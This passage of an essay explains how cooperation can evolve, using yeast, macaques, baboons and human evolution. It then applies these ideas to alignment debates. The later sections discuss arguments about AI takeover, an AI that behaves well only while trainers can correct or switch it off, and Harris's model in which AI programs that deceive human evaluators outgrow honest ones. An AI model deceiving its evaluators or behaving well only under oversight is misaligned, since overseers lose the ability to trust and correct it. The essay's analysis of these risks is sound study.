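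If helping no longer brings a return, enforcement can take the return's place by lowering the fitness of individuals that don't help. Ågren, Davies and Foster titled their article on the subject *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*. Punishing others usually has a downside for the punisher, so enforcement will last only if punishers or their relatives also gain from it.

Even without any of these supports, helping takes time to disappear. If helpers have a 1% disadvantage and one individual in a million initially doesn't help, helpers take about 1,400 generations to fall to half of the population. If the returns from helping come back before then, most of the population will still be helpers.

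How long helping lasts also depends on how selective the disposition is. An animal that helps everyone keeps losing fitness for as long as its help brings no return, whereas one that helps only partners that help it in return soon stops. Selection against the selective disposition is therefore weak, and it may survive a long period without use. This also means an animal can keep the disposition to help but still refuse to help in new conditions.

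## Evidence from yeast, monkeys and human evolution

Models can show that a change of environment could make helping advantageous, but we need experiments and field studies to know whether it does. The best-controlled evidence comes from baker's yeast, because researchers can change one condition at a time and watch hundreds of generations.

### Yeast that share digested sugar

To feed on sucrose (table sugar), a yeast cell makes an enzyme called invertase, which splits the sucrose into simpler sugars just outside the cell's membrane. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009), Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden found that about 99% of these simpler sugars drift away before the cell can take them in. Other cells can then eat them, including mutants that biologists call cheats, which make no invertase and so avoid the burden of producing it.

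In Gore's well-mixed cultures, cheats and cooperators each increased when rare, so the two coexisted. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game. *Why humans might help strangers* explains the name with two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to clear it, but would rather do the work than stay stuck.

The 1% that producers keep matters so much because a little glucose helps a starving cell far more than a well-fed one. In a model like the one Gore and his colleagues used, growth is proportional to the available glucose raised to the power 0.15. Suppose that when every cell is a producer, the glucose level and the growth rate are both 1, before subtracting the growth lost to making invertase. A lone producer among cheats has only its own 1%, but before the same subtraction it grows at a rate of 0.01^0.15, or about 0.50, while the cheats have nothing to eat. It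 therefore outgrows them if making invertase reduces growth by less than 0.50. A lone cheat among producers misses out on that 1%, which lowers its growth by only about 0.0015, so it outgrows them if making invertase reduces growth by more than that. If the reduction is between these two values, neither type can eliminate the other.

If making invertase lowers growth by 0.01, producers settle at about 10% of the population, and if it lowers growth by 0.05, they settle at about 1%. Adding glucose also favours cheats. If the added glucose is a fifth of what a population of producers would release, a lone producer's extra 1% of glucose raises its growth by only about 0.006, so producers that lose 0.01 by making invertase die out. In the laboratory, Gore and his colleagues changed the outcome by adding glucose and by limiting a nutrient that only the producers needed, which increased the growth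 they lost by making invertase.

Ordinary yeast also stop making invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they make it mainly when the cells around them do not. This is a simple form of the selective helping described earlier, which takes little from the helper when it brings nothing in return.

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* argues against calling this cooperation, because a producer alone on sucrose grows better than a non-producer alone. In that respect the producer resembles an elephant whose dung feeds beetles. The objection to the word is reasonable, but it supports the point about fitness, since a trait that benefits others can spread because its bearer keeps a small part of the benefit.

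It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, wrote that about a tenth of yeast strains cheat. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 wild strains and found that all of them made invertase. The only genetic variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences between strains may therefore reflect how much sucrose is available locally rather than a contest between producers and cheats.

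Yeast can also evolve ways to keep more of the sugar among producers. In *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* (2013), Koschwanez and colleagues evolved yeast in low sucrose and examined 12 successful clones. Eleven formed clumps, because their cells no longer separated fully after dividing, and ten made more invertase. In a clump, much of the sugar one cell loses reaches its relatives.

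### Clusters that are hard to leave

Clumping can also help cells for reasons unrelated to food. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, let ten populations of single-celled yeast settle each day and moved only the cells near the bottom to fresh medium. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and after 60 transfers, branching, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. These clusters were 34% fitter than single cells when the researchers selected for settling, and about 10% less fit when they did not. The 10% difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the disadvantage of clustering is less certain than its benefit.

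The first step was the loss of a single gene's function, which keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. Each new cluster breaks off at one cell and consists of that cell's descendants, so its members are usually genetically identical. Their relatedness in Hamilton's rule is then 1, so a gene that makes some cells die can spread if the other cells gain more than the dead cells lose.

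Something like this seems to have happened. As the clusters grew larger, a higher share of their cells killed themselves. Dead cells are weak links where a cluster can break, so it releases more and smaller offspring. Between transfers 14 and 60, the offspring in one population shrank from 40% of their parent's size to under 20%. To test whether cell death was the cause, Ratcliff and his colleagues used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in the earlier clusters from 0.2% to 2.7%. The offspring of those clusters shrank to less than 30% of their parent's size.

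Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, modelled mutations that keep clusters from disappearing once settling no longer matters. Some of these ratcheting mutations raise the fitness of cells in a group but lower that of cells living alone. Others reduce the chance that a further mutation will produce single cells.

In a hypothetical example of the first kind, a mutation, R, raises fitness by 5% in clusters and lowers it by 20% in single cells. The table gives fitness when there is no selection for settling.

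| | Without R | With R |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Clusters | 0.90 | 0.945 |

Without R, a mutant that returns to living alone gains fitness and spreads. Once the clusters have R, returning to single cells lowers fitness from 0.945 to 0.80, and losing R lowers it to 0.90. The clusters are now on a local peak, although the original single cells would still be fitter. R spread because it helped clusters, and as a side effect it made returning to single cells harmful.

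*Geometry shapes evolution of early multicellularity* (2014) suggests that the higher rate of cell death stabilises multicellularity in this way. A higher death rate can increase the number of clusters, but a single-celled mutant that inherited it would only lose cells. According to the paper, nobody knows whether such stabilising traits are common.

Ratcliff and his colleagues also transferred three populations of snowflake yeast 35 times without selecting for settling, and detected no single-celled invaders. This is only weak evidence of a ratchet. If the yeast multiplied a hundredfold between transfers and single cells grew 10% faster, a mutant that started as one cell in a billion would have reached only about 1% of the population by the end. Mutations that restore a broken gene are also usually much rarer than mutations that break it, which could explain the result without any later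 adaptation.

Single cells do not always disappear, either. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the experiment with a yeast species separated from the first by about 100 million years of evolution. Clusters evolved in all ten populations by the tenth round, but single-celled free-riders persisted.

Ratcliff's team chose settling because it is convenient, not because it is common in nature. A more natural advantage might be shelter, since the outer cells of a group can protect the inner ones from stress. *Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* derives a condition for when this protection outweighs the growth lost to a multicellular stage. If the stress lasts long enough to reach all the inner cells, the lost growth must be less than R − ln(1 + R), where R now stands for the ratio of inner to outer cells when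 a group forms. This limit is about 0.31 for a group with equal numbers of inner and outer cells, and about 1.61 for one with three times as many inner cells as outer ones. Whether a stressful environment favours living together can therefore depend on the shape of the group.

### Macaques after a hurricane

In September 2017, Hurricane Maria destroyed 63% of the vegetation on Cayo Santiago, a small island off Puerto Rico where rhesus macaques live. Afternoon shade became scarce, and exposed ground often exceeded 40°C. Rhesus macaques are among the most despotic primates, so researchers expected them to fight over the shade.

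Instead, the monkeys became more tolerant. *Ecological disturbance alters the adaptive benefits of social ties* (Testard, Shergold and colleagues, 2024) analysed ten years of records on 790 adults. In the year after the storm, its measure of how often a monkey was within two metres of another more than tripled. The measure later fell but stayed above its earlier level for the rest of the study, and aggression declined. The population was no larger than before, and the monkeys weren't just crowding into the remaining shade, since they also spent more time together on cool mornings, often in the open.

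Tolerant monkeys were also more likely to survive. Of 431 adults followed after the hurricane, 155 died. Monkeys with about 13 more companions than average had a 42% lower risk of death. Time spent near others in the hot afternoon predicted survival better than time near others in the morning, which suggests that access to shade was the reason. Testard and her colleagues found no evidence that tolerance affected survival in the years before the hurricane.

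This is close to a natural test of the claim that a changed environment can make a prosocial trait beneficial, but researchers did not assign companions at random, and sick monkeys may have had fewer of them. The study also found no link before the storm, when 111 monkeys in the sample died, but that does not prove there was none. *Reduced injury risk links sociality to survival in a group-living primate* cites earlier studies on the island that linked friendly partners and social status to survival, so the hurricane probably changed which relationships mattered rather than making social ties valuable for the first time.

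The kind of shortage may have mattered too. *Trade-offs between sociality and gastrointestinal parasite infection* notes that staff feed the monkeys daily, so the monkeys were not competing for dwindling food. A monkey may lose almost nothing by sharing shade, but food that one monkey eats is no longer available to others. Grooming did not consistently increase after the storm, so the study is better evidence of tolerance that requires little sacrifice than of help that requires a lot.

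The response was far too fast for genetic change. Macaques take several years to mature, and many of the animals that became more tolerant had lived through the storm. They could already adjust their behaviour, and did so when conditions changed. Lauren Brent, a member of the team, said in a University of Exeter statement that this flexibility had surprised the researchers and that other species might lack it. Selection could still make later generations more tolerant if tolerance is heritable and shade remains scarce, but Testard and her colleagues have not shown that tolerance is heritable. They also point out that close contact can spread disease, which could eventually outweigh the benefit.

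### A baboon troop that stayed gentle

The macaques' island was still short of shade when the study ended, so their behaviour could have depended on current conditions. A troop of olive baboons in Kenya kept its habits after the event that produced them had ended. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* (Sapolsky and Share, 2004) describes how the more aggressive males of Forest Troop used to compete with a neighbouring troop for food at a tourist lodge's rubbish pit. Infected meat from the pit caused an outbreak of tuberculosis in 1983. By 1986, all of these males, who made up nearly half of the troop's adult males, had died, and the surviving males were unusually unaggressive.

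Male baboons leave their birth troop at puberty, and by 1993 every adult male in Forest Troop had joined after the outbreak. Yet the new males behaved like the survivors. They fought about as often as males in other troops, but high-ranking males directed less of their aggression at males ranked far below them. Males also attacked females less, and males and females groomed each other more. Low-ranking males did not have the raised levels of stress hormones found in the troop before the outbreak.

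The males had come from several different troops, so inherited gentleness is an unlikely explanation. Sapolsky and Share think newcomers either copied the residents or became calmer because of how females treated them. Females in Forest Troop groomed new males sooner than females elsewhere did, apparently whether or not the males behaved well. The troop also had about two females for every male, which might have reduced competition, but the same pattern had not appeared in five earlier studies of troops with similar ratios.

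Baboons can plausibly learn a social style, because they already learn much of their social order. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* describes how a young female learns which opponents her mother and sisters will help her against, and ends up ranked close to her mother. But this was one troop, with ten males in the later period, and the researchers could follow the arrival of only five newcomers. It is a good example of cultural persistence, but it provides little evidence of how often such a culture arises or how long it usually lasts.

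Sapolsky and Share also did not compare how many offspring gentle and aggressive males had, so their study doesn't show whether being gentle helped males reproduce. They thought an aggressive newcomer might exploit the others, and that the culture could collapse if many males arrived at once. A single male who took the troop's habits elsewhere would probably do badly, but two who moved together might do well by cooperating with each other. As in the stag hunt, the value of being gentle would depend on how many other males were gentle.

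### Where human kindness came from

Nobody can replay human evolution or measure whether ancestors who helped one another were fitter than those who did not. Researchers infer what happened from living people, other primates and fossils, so the evidence is much weaker than it is for yeast. The main hypotheses also differ on whether kindness reduced fitness overall.

In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2012) proposed the interdependence hypothesis, which holds that early humans came to depend on finding food together because they could no longer get enough alone. Each then had a stake in keeping its partners alive. If losing a partner would reduce an individual's fitness by 10 units, and sharing food lowers the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points, the giver benefits on average when sharing reduces its own fitness by less than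 2 units. People also had to be good partners to be chosen again. Later, in their account, as groups grew and competed, concern for partners spread to the whole group and became a matter of shared norms.

The best evidence comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In experiments that Katharina Hamann and colleagues published in 2011, one child of a pair ended up with three rewards and the other with one. Three-year-olds were more likely to even out the shares if they had worked together for the rewards than if they had received them as a windfall. For chimpanzees, working together made little difference. But three-year-olds have already had time to learn about sharing, and the experiments cannot show what drove the change in our ancestors. They may have become tolerant for some other reason, which then allowed them to forage together. If Tomasello is right, kindness towards partners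 was an adaptation that benefited the helper on balance.

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy traced the origin to childcare instead. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she argued that human children need food and care for so long that mothers could not have raised them without help from grandmothers, siblings, fathers and others. Children who were good at engaging these helpers survived more often, so humans evolved to be unusually interested in what others feel and want. Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed 45 studies in 2008 and found that in almost all of them, at least one relative besides the mother improved children's chances of survival. Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014) tested 15 primate species, including humans, and found that those with more shared childcare were more willing to provide food for others.

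The main difficulty is that the comparison relies heavily on marmosets and tamarins, which are closely related and may have inherited both traits from the same ancestor, so they count as little more than one independent case. They also share childcare without having anything like human cooperation, so shared childcare isn't enough to produce it. On this hypothesis, kindness began as help for relatives, which Hamilton's rule can explain without crossing a fitness valley. Kindness to strangers would be a by-product or need a further explanation.

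According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans evolved to be less aggressive. Richard Wrangham, a primatologist, argued in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that once our ancestors could plan together, they killed men who bullied the group. Over many generations, this selected against reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a threat or frustration. Brian Hare, in *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017), put more weight on the advantages of being friendly. Both cite domestic animals, in which tameness often comes with changes in appearance, and human fossils, which show that faces became smaller and brows less heavy. In a Russian experiment that began in 1959, breeding foxes only for tameness also produced some with floppy ears and patches of white fur.

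Critics have since weakened the fox evidence. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes came from fur farms where people had already bred them for decades, and that some of the supposed side effects existed before the experiment. Smaller faces could also have other causes, such as softer food. Being slow to anger is not the same as being kind, and Wrangham himself stresses that humans are very capable of planned violence. If the hypothesis is right, kindness may be partly a by-product of selection for restraint. Restraint would have been little disadvantage once bullies risked execution. The baboon troop also lost its aggressive males, but it kept its gentler habits through learning, whereas Wrangham's account requires a genetic change.

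Cultural group selection is the hypothesis that most easily allows for a trait that lowers an individual's fitness. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others argue that groups with more cooperative norms grow, win conflicts or attract imitators, so their norms spread. Migration usually undermines selection between groups, but it matters less here because migrants can adopt local customs, and conformity and punishment help keep groups culturally different.

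We can put numbers on this. Let F be the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups and not within them. Cooperation spreads if its benefit to a group, measured in the same units as its cost to an individual, satisfies

benefit / cost > (1 − F) / F

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring nations and found an F of about 0.08 for cultural values and about 0.005 for genes. At those values, the benefit would have to be about 12 times the cost for a cultural trait and about 200 times the cost for a genetic one.

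This makes cultural group selection more plausible than genetic group selection, but does not show that it happened. Differences between modern nations are an uncertain guide to ancient bands, and groups may differ in their values without the more cooperative ones replacing the rest. The process may also be slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out to estimate that a cultural trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Groups also often enforce their norms, so their culture may have removed the disadvantage of sharing rather than led people to share despite it.

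These hypotheses can be combined. For example, shared childcare could have made our ancestors tolerant enough to forage together, and competition between groups could then have spread norms of sharing. Under most of these hypotheses, selection would have favored helping relatives and regular partners, so we have little need to suppose that this kind of kindness evolved by crossing a fitness valley.

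Kindness to strangers one will never meet again is harder to explain, but even that may have done the helper little harm on average. Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that people can rarely be sure a meeting is the last. Suppose a helper loses 1 unit by helping and gains 10 by starting a lasting partnership. Helping then brings a net gain on average if there is more than a one in ten chance that the stranger will become a partner, even though most individual acts bring no return. A disposition that evolved this way could still leave people worse off now, if those in large cities meet far more strangers who never return the favour than their ancestors did.

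## From human evolution to the values of AI systems: the arguments

Even if human kindness could evolve without crossing a fitness valley, that would not show that minds people build would also become kind. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They repeatedly adjust the numbers in a large network so that its outputs score better, usually by a method called gradient descent. Humans are the only known case of a blind process producing generally intelligent minds. Writers on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) have drawn opposite conclusions from that case.

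### Kindness as an accident of primate history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they think human kindness came from a shortcut. In their account, our ancestors benefited from predicting who would befriend or betray them, but brains are hard to predict. Each ancestor's own brain was a good model, because it worked much like everyone else's. So our ancestors evolved a way of imagining being someone else, and they felt some of what they imagined. This is why people wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe.

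Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent can't take the same shortcut because a network doesn't start with a humanlike brain. The network has no toes or pain signals and must learn from scratch what humans are like. They admit that their account is a guess and that the true one is probably more complicated.

They also think timing mattered, because our ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to work out whom to help. As a result, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill. A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have tracked exactly who shared 50% of its genes and who shared 12.5%, and never felt kinship with anyone else. Cultural accidents also contributed, such as the Christian belief that souls are equal before God, which they credit with a role in ending slavery. They would not be shocked if only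 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI is much less likely to be kind than an alien species is.

Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, had already made a more general case against the hope that kindness is a common result when a young mind grows up among other agents and does better by treating them well. People who hold this hope point out that sociopathy hasn't reached fixation in humans, because people can often tell who doesn't care about them. Soares replied that an agent can win trust in other ways, such as by building a record of honesty or making its reasoning easy to inspect. Even an agent that adopts some of its partners' aims has to settle how many to adopt, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to punish, and a different mind might settle these in ways that we would not call kind.

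He also thinks kindness might not survive reflection. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could remove the inconsistency by being kind to distant people too, or by no longer being kind to anyone.

Biology supports part of this. Separate populations often evolve the same function by different means, as woodpeckers and the aye-aye did, so we might expect cooperation to recur more reliably than the feelings that motivate it in humans. Lenski's experiment with bacteria also shows that populations can do equally well in the conditions they evolved in but very differently in others. Similarly, two AI systems that behaved equally well in training could behave very differently outside it.

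But the shortcut is a poor reason to think that kindness is rare among evolved species, because any social animal lives among others with brains like its own and could use the shortcut too. It is a better reason to expect AI systems to differ from us, but lacking the shortcut rules out only one way of coming to care about others' pain. A network that learns to predict human writing must somehow represent what hurts people, and the argument doesn't show that only the human way of representing pain can lead to caring about it. Soares offers empathy as an example of how a different design could lead to different values, not as proof that AI systems will lack it.

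### Rare path or common outcome

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that human kindness has many accidental causes but denies that this makes kindness rare. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints his exchange with Soares. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He is asking only whether an AI would spend a tiny part of its resources on giving weaker creatures what they want. He estimates that humanity spends well over a millionth of its resources this way. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to him about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he finds that confidence strange because humanity, the one known case, spends so much more.

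Yudkowsky had listed roughly ten features of human history that encouraged kindness. Christiano replied that each seems to contribute separately, and that other minds would have their own features that encourage it. Suppose that each of ten features independently has an even chance of occurring in a species. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, only 1 species in 1,024 has none, but if kindness needs all ten, only 1 in 1,024 has any. Mutations differ in the same way, since some help on their own and others help only in combination. Nobody has measured which of these two cases kindness resembles.

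The calculation also assumes that the features vary independently. An AI could lack most of them at once, because it has no body, no relatives and no childhood. Christiano answers that other features of AI systems might have the same effect. Their training rewards them for being kind to people, and they learn to imitate humans, who are often kind.

Both sides rely on an assumption close to their conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares must assume that kindness is rare among possible minds, because a long list of accidents in a trait's history doesn't show that the trait is rare. One could write such a list for sabre teeth too, yet they evolved at least five times in mammals. Christiano treats human kindness as a sample from which we can learn about AI. That is reasonable only if evolved and trained minds are alike in whatever produces kindness, which is the point in dispute.

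Other animals might enlarge the sample. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* objected to the title because "niceness values occur often and reliably in nature". A commenter on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* explains this with the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread locally, so cooperators tend to meet other cooperators, much as the hunters in the earlier stag hunt did better by hunting with relatives. Animals also tend to meet the same partners repeatedly. These conditions are common, so cooperation can evolve without a rare path. But they explain only helping that brings a return, and the commenter doubts that they apply to a powerful AI, which wouldn't have evolved alongside us.

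Soares's main reply to Christiano was that "giving weaker creatures what they want" can mean too many things. An AI might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Christiano thought that a sensible helper would notice that people disliked its help and try something else. Soares conceded a little, and put the chance that an AI would keep people alive but alter them to suit itself at 1 in 1,000 or more. Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expected kindness to lose its ordinary meaning as a mind became more powerful. The mind might decide, for example, that ideal minds it could create deserve more consideration than the people who already exist.

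Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas AI training continues as the system becomes more capable, and further optimisation might eventually remove kindness. He added that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. The biology of helping supports that condition, since selection removes a helpful disposition only when it has a net fitness cost. If a disposition lowered fitness by one part in a million in a population of 10,000, Kimura's formula gives it about 99% of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation. Selection would hardly act against such a disposition, but it wouldn't preserve it either.

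### Kindness between unequals

Kindness may be stable only because people mostly deal with others about as strong as themselves. Reciprocity depends on what the partner can give back. If a helper gives up 1 unit and a weak partner can return only 0.5, the helper loses even when another meeting is certain. Enforcement may fail too, since people might not be able to control an AI the way Wrangham's groups controlled their bullies. Soares notes that power corrupts humans, and warns that a different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody thought to guard against.

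Christiano objects that people care a little about cows, which have no power over us. Infants are a better example, because they are almost helpless and, on Hrdy's hypothesis, human kindness began with caring for them. But evolution favored this care because infants carried their relatives' genes into the next generation, and AI systems have no such stake in us. So kindness toward a much weaker party can evolve, as long as it brings a benefit that doesn't depend on that party's strength. Partner choice could also provide such a benefit, if an AI's treatment of people affected whether other AI systems or companies would deal with it.

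The objection is harder to answer when helping is conditional. An AI that helped only those who could repay or punish it would behave well as long as its trainers could correct it or switch it off, so its good behaviour then is weak evidence about what it would do with more power. Christiano's example of cows shows that at least some human kindness isn't conditional in this way. It also shows the limits of that kindness, since he accepts that people kill cows when doing so serves another goal.

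### Whether evolution missed its target

A second argument, made by Soares, is that natural selection optimised our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Yet humans did not come to care about this fitness, Soares argues, and they invented condoms once they were clever enough. Similarly, training an AI to score well on some goal might not make it care about that goal.

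Kaj Sotala, another writer on alignment, thinks this misdescribes selection. Selection changes traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became more common. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Selection favoured the fitter moths in both periods, but the fitter colour had changed.

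He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant. The breeder lets all of the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed. If every breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each original copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each original copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant is fitter, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, because the breeder was choosing moths for their colour.

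On this view, selection gave humans several desires, including to have sex, to have children and to look after them, and people still have all of these. Limiting family size isn't new either. Foragers who could not carry a second small child often killed newborns or let them die. Sotala concludes that human history gives weak evidence for optimism. An AI that people had selected only for caring about human values might hold to that more firmly than we hold to our mixture of desires.

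Critics reply that old desires can produce very new actions. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but they led to the eradication of smallpox only once people knew enough. A system could likewise keep the motives it had in training and act on them in ways its trainers never saw. Sotala accepts this but rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable, since we can still understand the characters in Homer.

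He is right that selection has no target beyond the traits it favours at the time, as the earlier examples of changing environments show. But his hopeful conclusion also requires that trainers can select for caring about people as directly as the breeder selects for colour. The breeder can see colour, whereas trainers see only behaviour, and a system that cares about people may behave just like one that has learned what trainers reward. The gap that Soares describes can therefore reappear between what trainers want and what they select.

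Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He judges evolution by its result, measured by something like the number of copies of human genes. By that measure, humans do more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually led species to stop having children, he argues, we might expect to find their ruins. He acknowledges that we could never have observed our own species failing in this way, which weakens the evidence.

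Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One described a gene that makes everyone reproduce less but whose carriers still reproduce slightly more than other individuals. It spreads to fixation even if the species dwindles. This is sound biology, and the defectors in the earlier prisoner's dilemma spread in the same way while mean fitness fell. Another commenter replied that this isn't what people mean by evolutionary success, since a gene can become more common than its rivals while its species dies out. Cannell thinks the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans have succeeded by any reasonable one. One critic called his measure a "retcon", a purpose he had given evolution after seeing the result.

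The large human population shows that people can depart from maximising their reproduction without dying out, which matters if extinction is the outcome we fear. But it doesn't show that evolution made humans care about inclusive fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

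Cannell's commenters also debated whether selection will correct low birth rates, since people who want more children will leave more descendants. It may, but that would take many generations. Eventual correction is little reassurance about AI if the mistake does its harm first.

### Whether training resembles evolution at all

Pope (2023) argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that we should stop citing evolution as evidence about AI. He mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead and its alignment will fail to keep up. Supporters of this prediction point to humans, whose technology advanced very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

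Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of what they had learned. In most species, what an animal learns during its life disappears at its death, and only genes pass to the next generation. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar store of discarded learning to draw on, because they already use most of their computing to train one large network.

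Pope makes a related point about values. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and rewards, but it could not correct the values each person then learned, whereas training changes the network that produces the behaviour. Modern people also did all their learning in the modern environment, rather than learning in the ancestral one and then moving. The difference between ancestral and modern behaviour is therefore a difference between two training runs, so it provides little evidence about how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change. Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison, though he doesn't claim it is a very good one.

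This is a strong objection to arguing from contraception to AI. It also removes Cannell's grounds for reassurance, since human success would be no better evidence about AI than human failure. But it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about empathy, which itself depends on AI training being unlike evolution. They use human history mainly to explain why we shouldn't expect AI training to repeat the human result.

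Pope's conclusion also depends on how people build AI. He accepts that abilities could rise quickly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. He considers collecting their own data riskier for values, because the feedback could lead a system away from what people want. If AI systems design their successors, people shape the later systems only indirectly, which removes some of the difference between AI development and evolution that Pope relies on.

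### Choosing a mind instead of repeating its history

Even if human kindness depended on an unusual history, engineers might still produce it without repeating that history. A reviewer of many posts on shard theory, which explains values through learning within a lifetime, made this case in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*. The reviewer agreed that rerunning the selection pressures of human evolution would be "a doomed plan", because they could easily produce a different result, but argued that ancestral history affects us today only through the minds it produced. If kindness depends on a particular mechanism in the brain, engineers could build that mechanism without recreating tribes or food shortages.

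Laboratory evolution supports this in a simple case. Weinreich's team could build the best of the 32 variants of TEM-1 instead of waiting for bacteria to find it. Salverda's team changed which mutations followed by choosing the first one. But both teams knew which mutations to make, and nobody knows which equivalent changes would make an AI kind. Another commenter on Soares's post, who spends most of his time studying human social drives, hopes that understanding them will help researchers predict which values an AI would learn. He thinks copying those drives exactly would be a very bad plan, partly because they may work only in a human body and a human family.

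Choosing the environment gives a trainer less control than choosing the mechanism. A training environment that rewards cooperation might produce kindness in one system and shrewd bargaining in another, just as alternating targets had no consistent effect in the simulations by Petak and colleagues.

Unlike evolution, trainers can restart, compare many runs and intervene when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that trainers would not have unlimited attempts with a superintelligent system. They add that humans differ a great deal in their values despite sharing nearly the same brain design, which is a bad sign for anyone who needs a repeatable result.

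Soares fears that reflection might then undo whatever the trainers achieved. The shard theory reviewer replied that an agent that already valued altruism would avoid changing itself in ways that threatened that value. This resembles entrenchment, in which later mutations make an earlier one harmful to reverse. The protection begins only once the agent firmly holds the value, and the reviewer agreed that this is probably difficult to achieve.

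### Competition for computing power

Competition may favour unkind AI systems even if trainers can make kind ones. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to any systems that vary and compete. Companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals would adopt AI systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power. Systems that pursued their own interests with little regard for humans would tend to persist. He proposed countering this by designing AI systems' motives carefully, restricting what the systems can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

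The biology of helping suggests that whether competition favours considerate AI systems depends on who rewards them. It does if customers and regulators can recognise such systems and prefer them, but if they can't tell the difference, competition favours systems that only seem considerate. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore assumes that regard for humans is a net disadvantage in the markets where AI systems compete, which may be true of only some markets.

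*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models part of this worry. Each program designs its successors. Humans don't control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness. Unlike a mutation in DNA, a new design can differ completely from its parent. The model never returns to an earlier program except as a copy, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree.

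In this model fitness need not rise. If every program designs one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero. A program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants. Suppose one line multiplies fourfold in its first generation and then stays the same size, while another halves and then grows by 50% per generation. The second line overtakes the first in the seventh generation. A bacterium with a harmful mutation has to wait for a second mutation to arise by chance, but a program might design a weaker successor that is likely to lead to a much stronger one. Humans would still have to give the weaker program enough computing power to continue.

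Harris then adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. This preserves each improvement. If programs' fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to that limit. But the theorem puts no bound on how long this takes, so the population might keep a poor design for a very long time first.

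His result on deception assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of one contribution from its capability and another from deceiving its human evaluators, and that the two qualities are independent and inherited independently. With η-locking and limited fitness, both then rise to the highest levels that programs can reach. For example, suppose capability adds at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 3. Among the most capable programs, the best deceivers then multiply 1.3 times as fast per generation as the honest ones. Starting from one in a million, they would outnumber the honest ones after about 53 generations.

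This result depends largely on the assumptions. If deception always helps a program and never interferes with its capability, we should expect selection to favour it. If evaluators caught and penalised most deceivers, or if deceiving used up effort that a program needed for its tasks, the fittest program might be honest. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by misleading a person.

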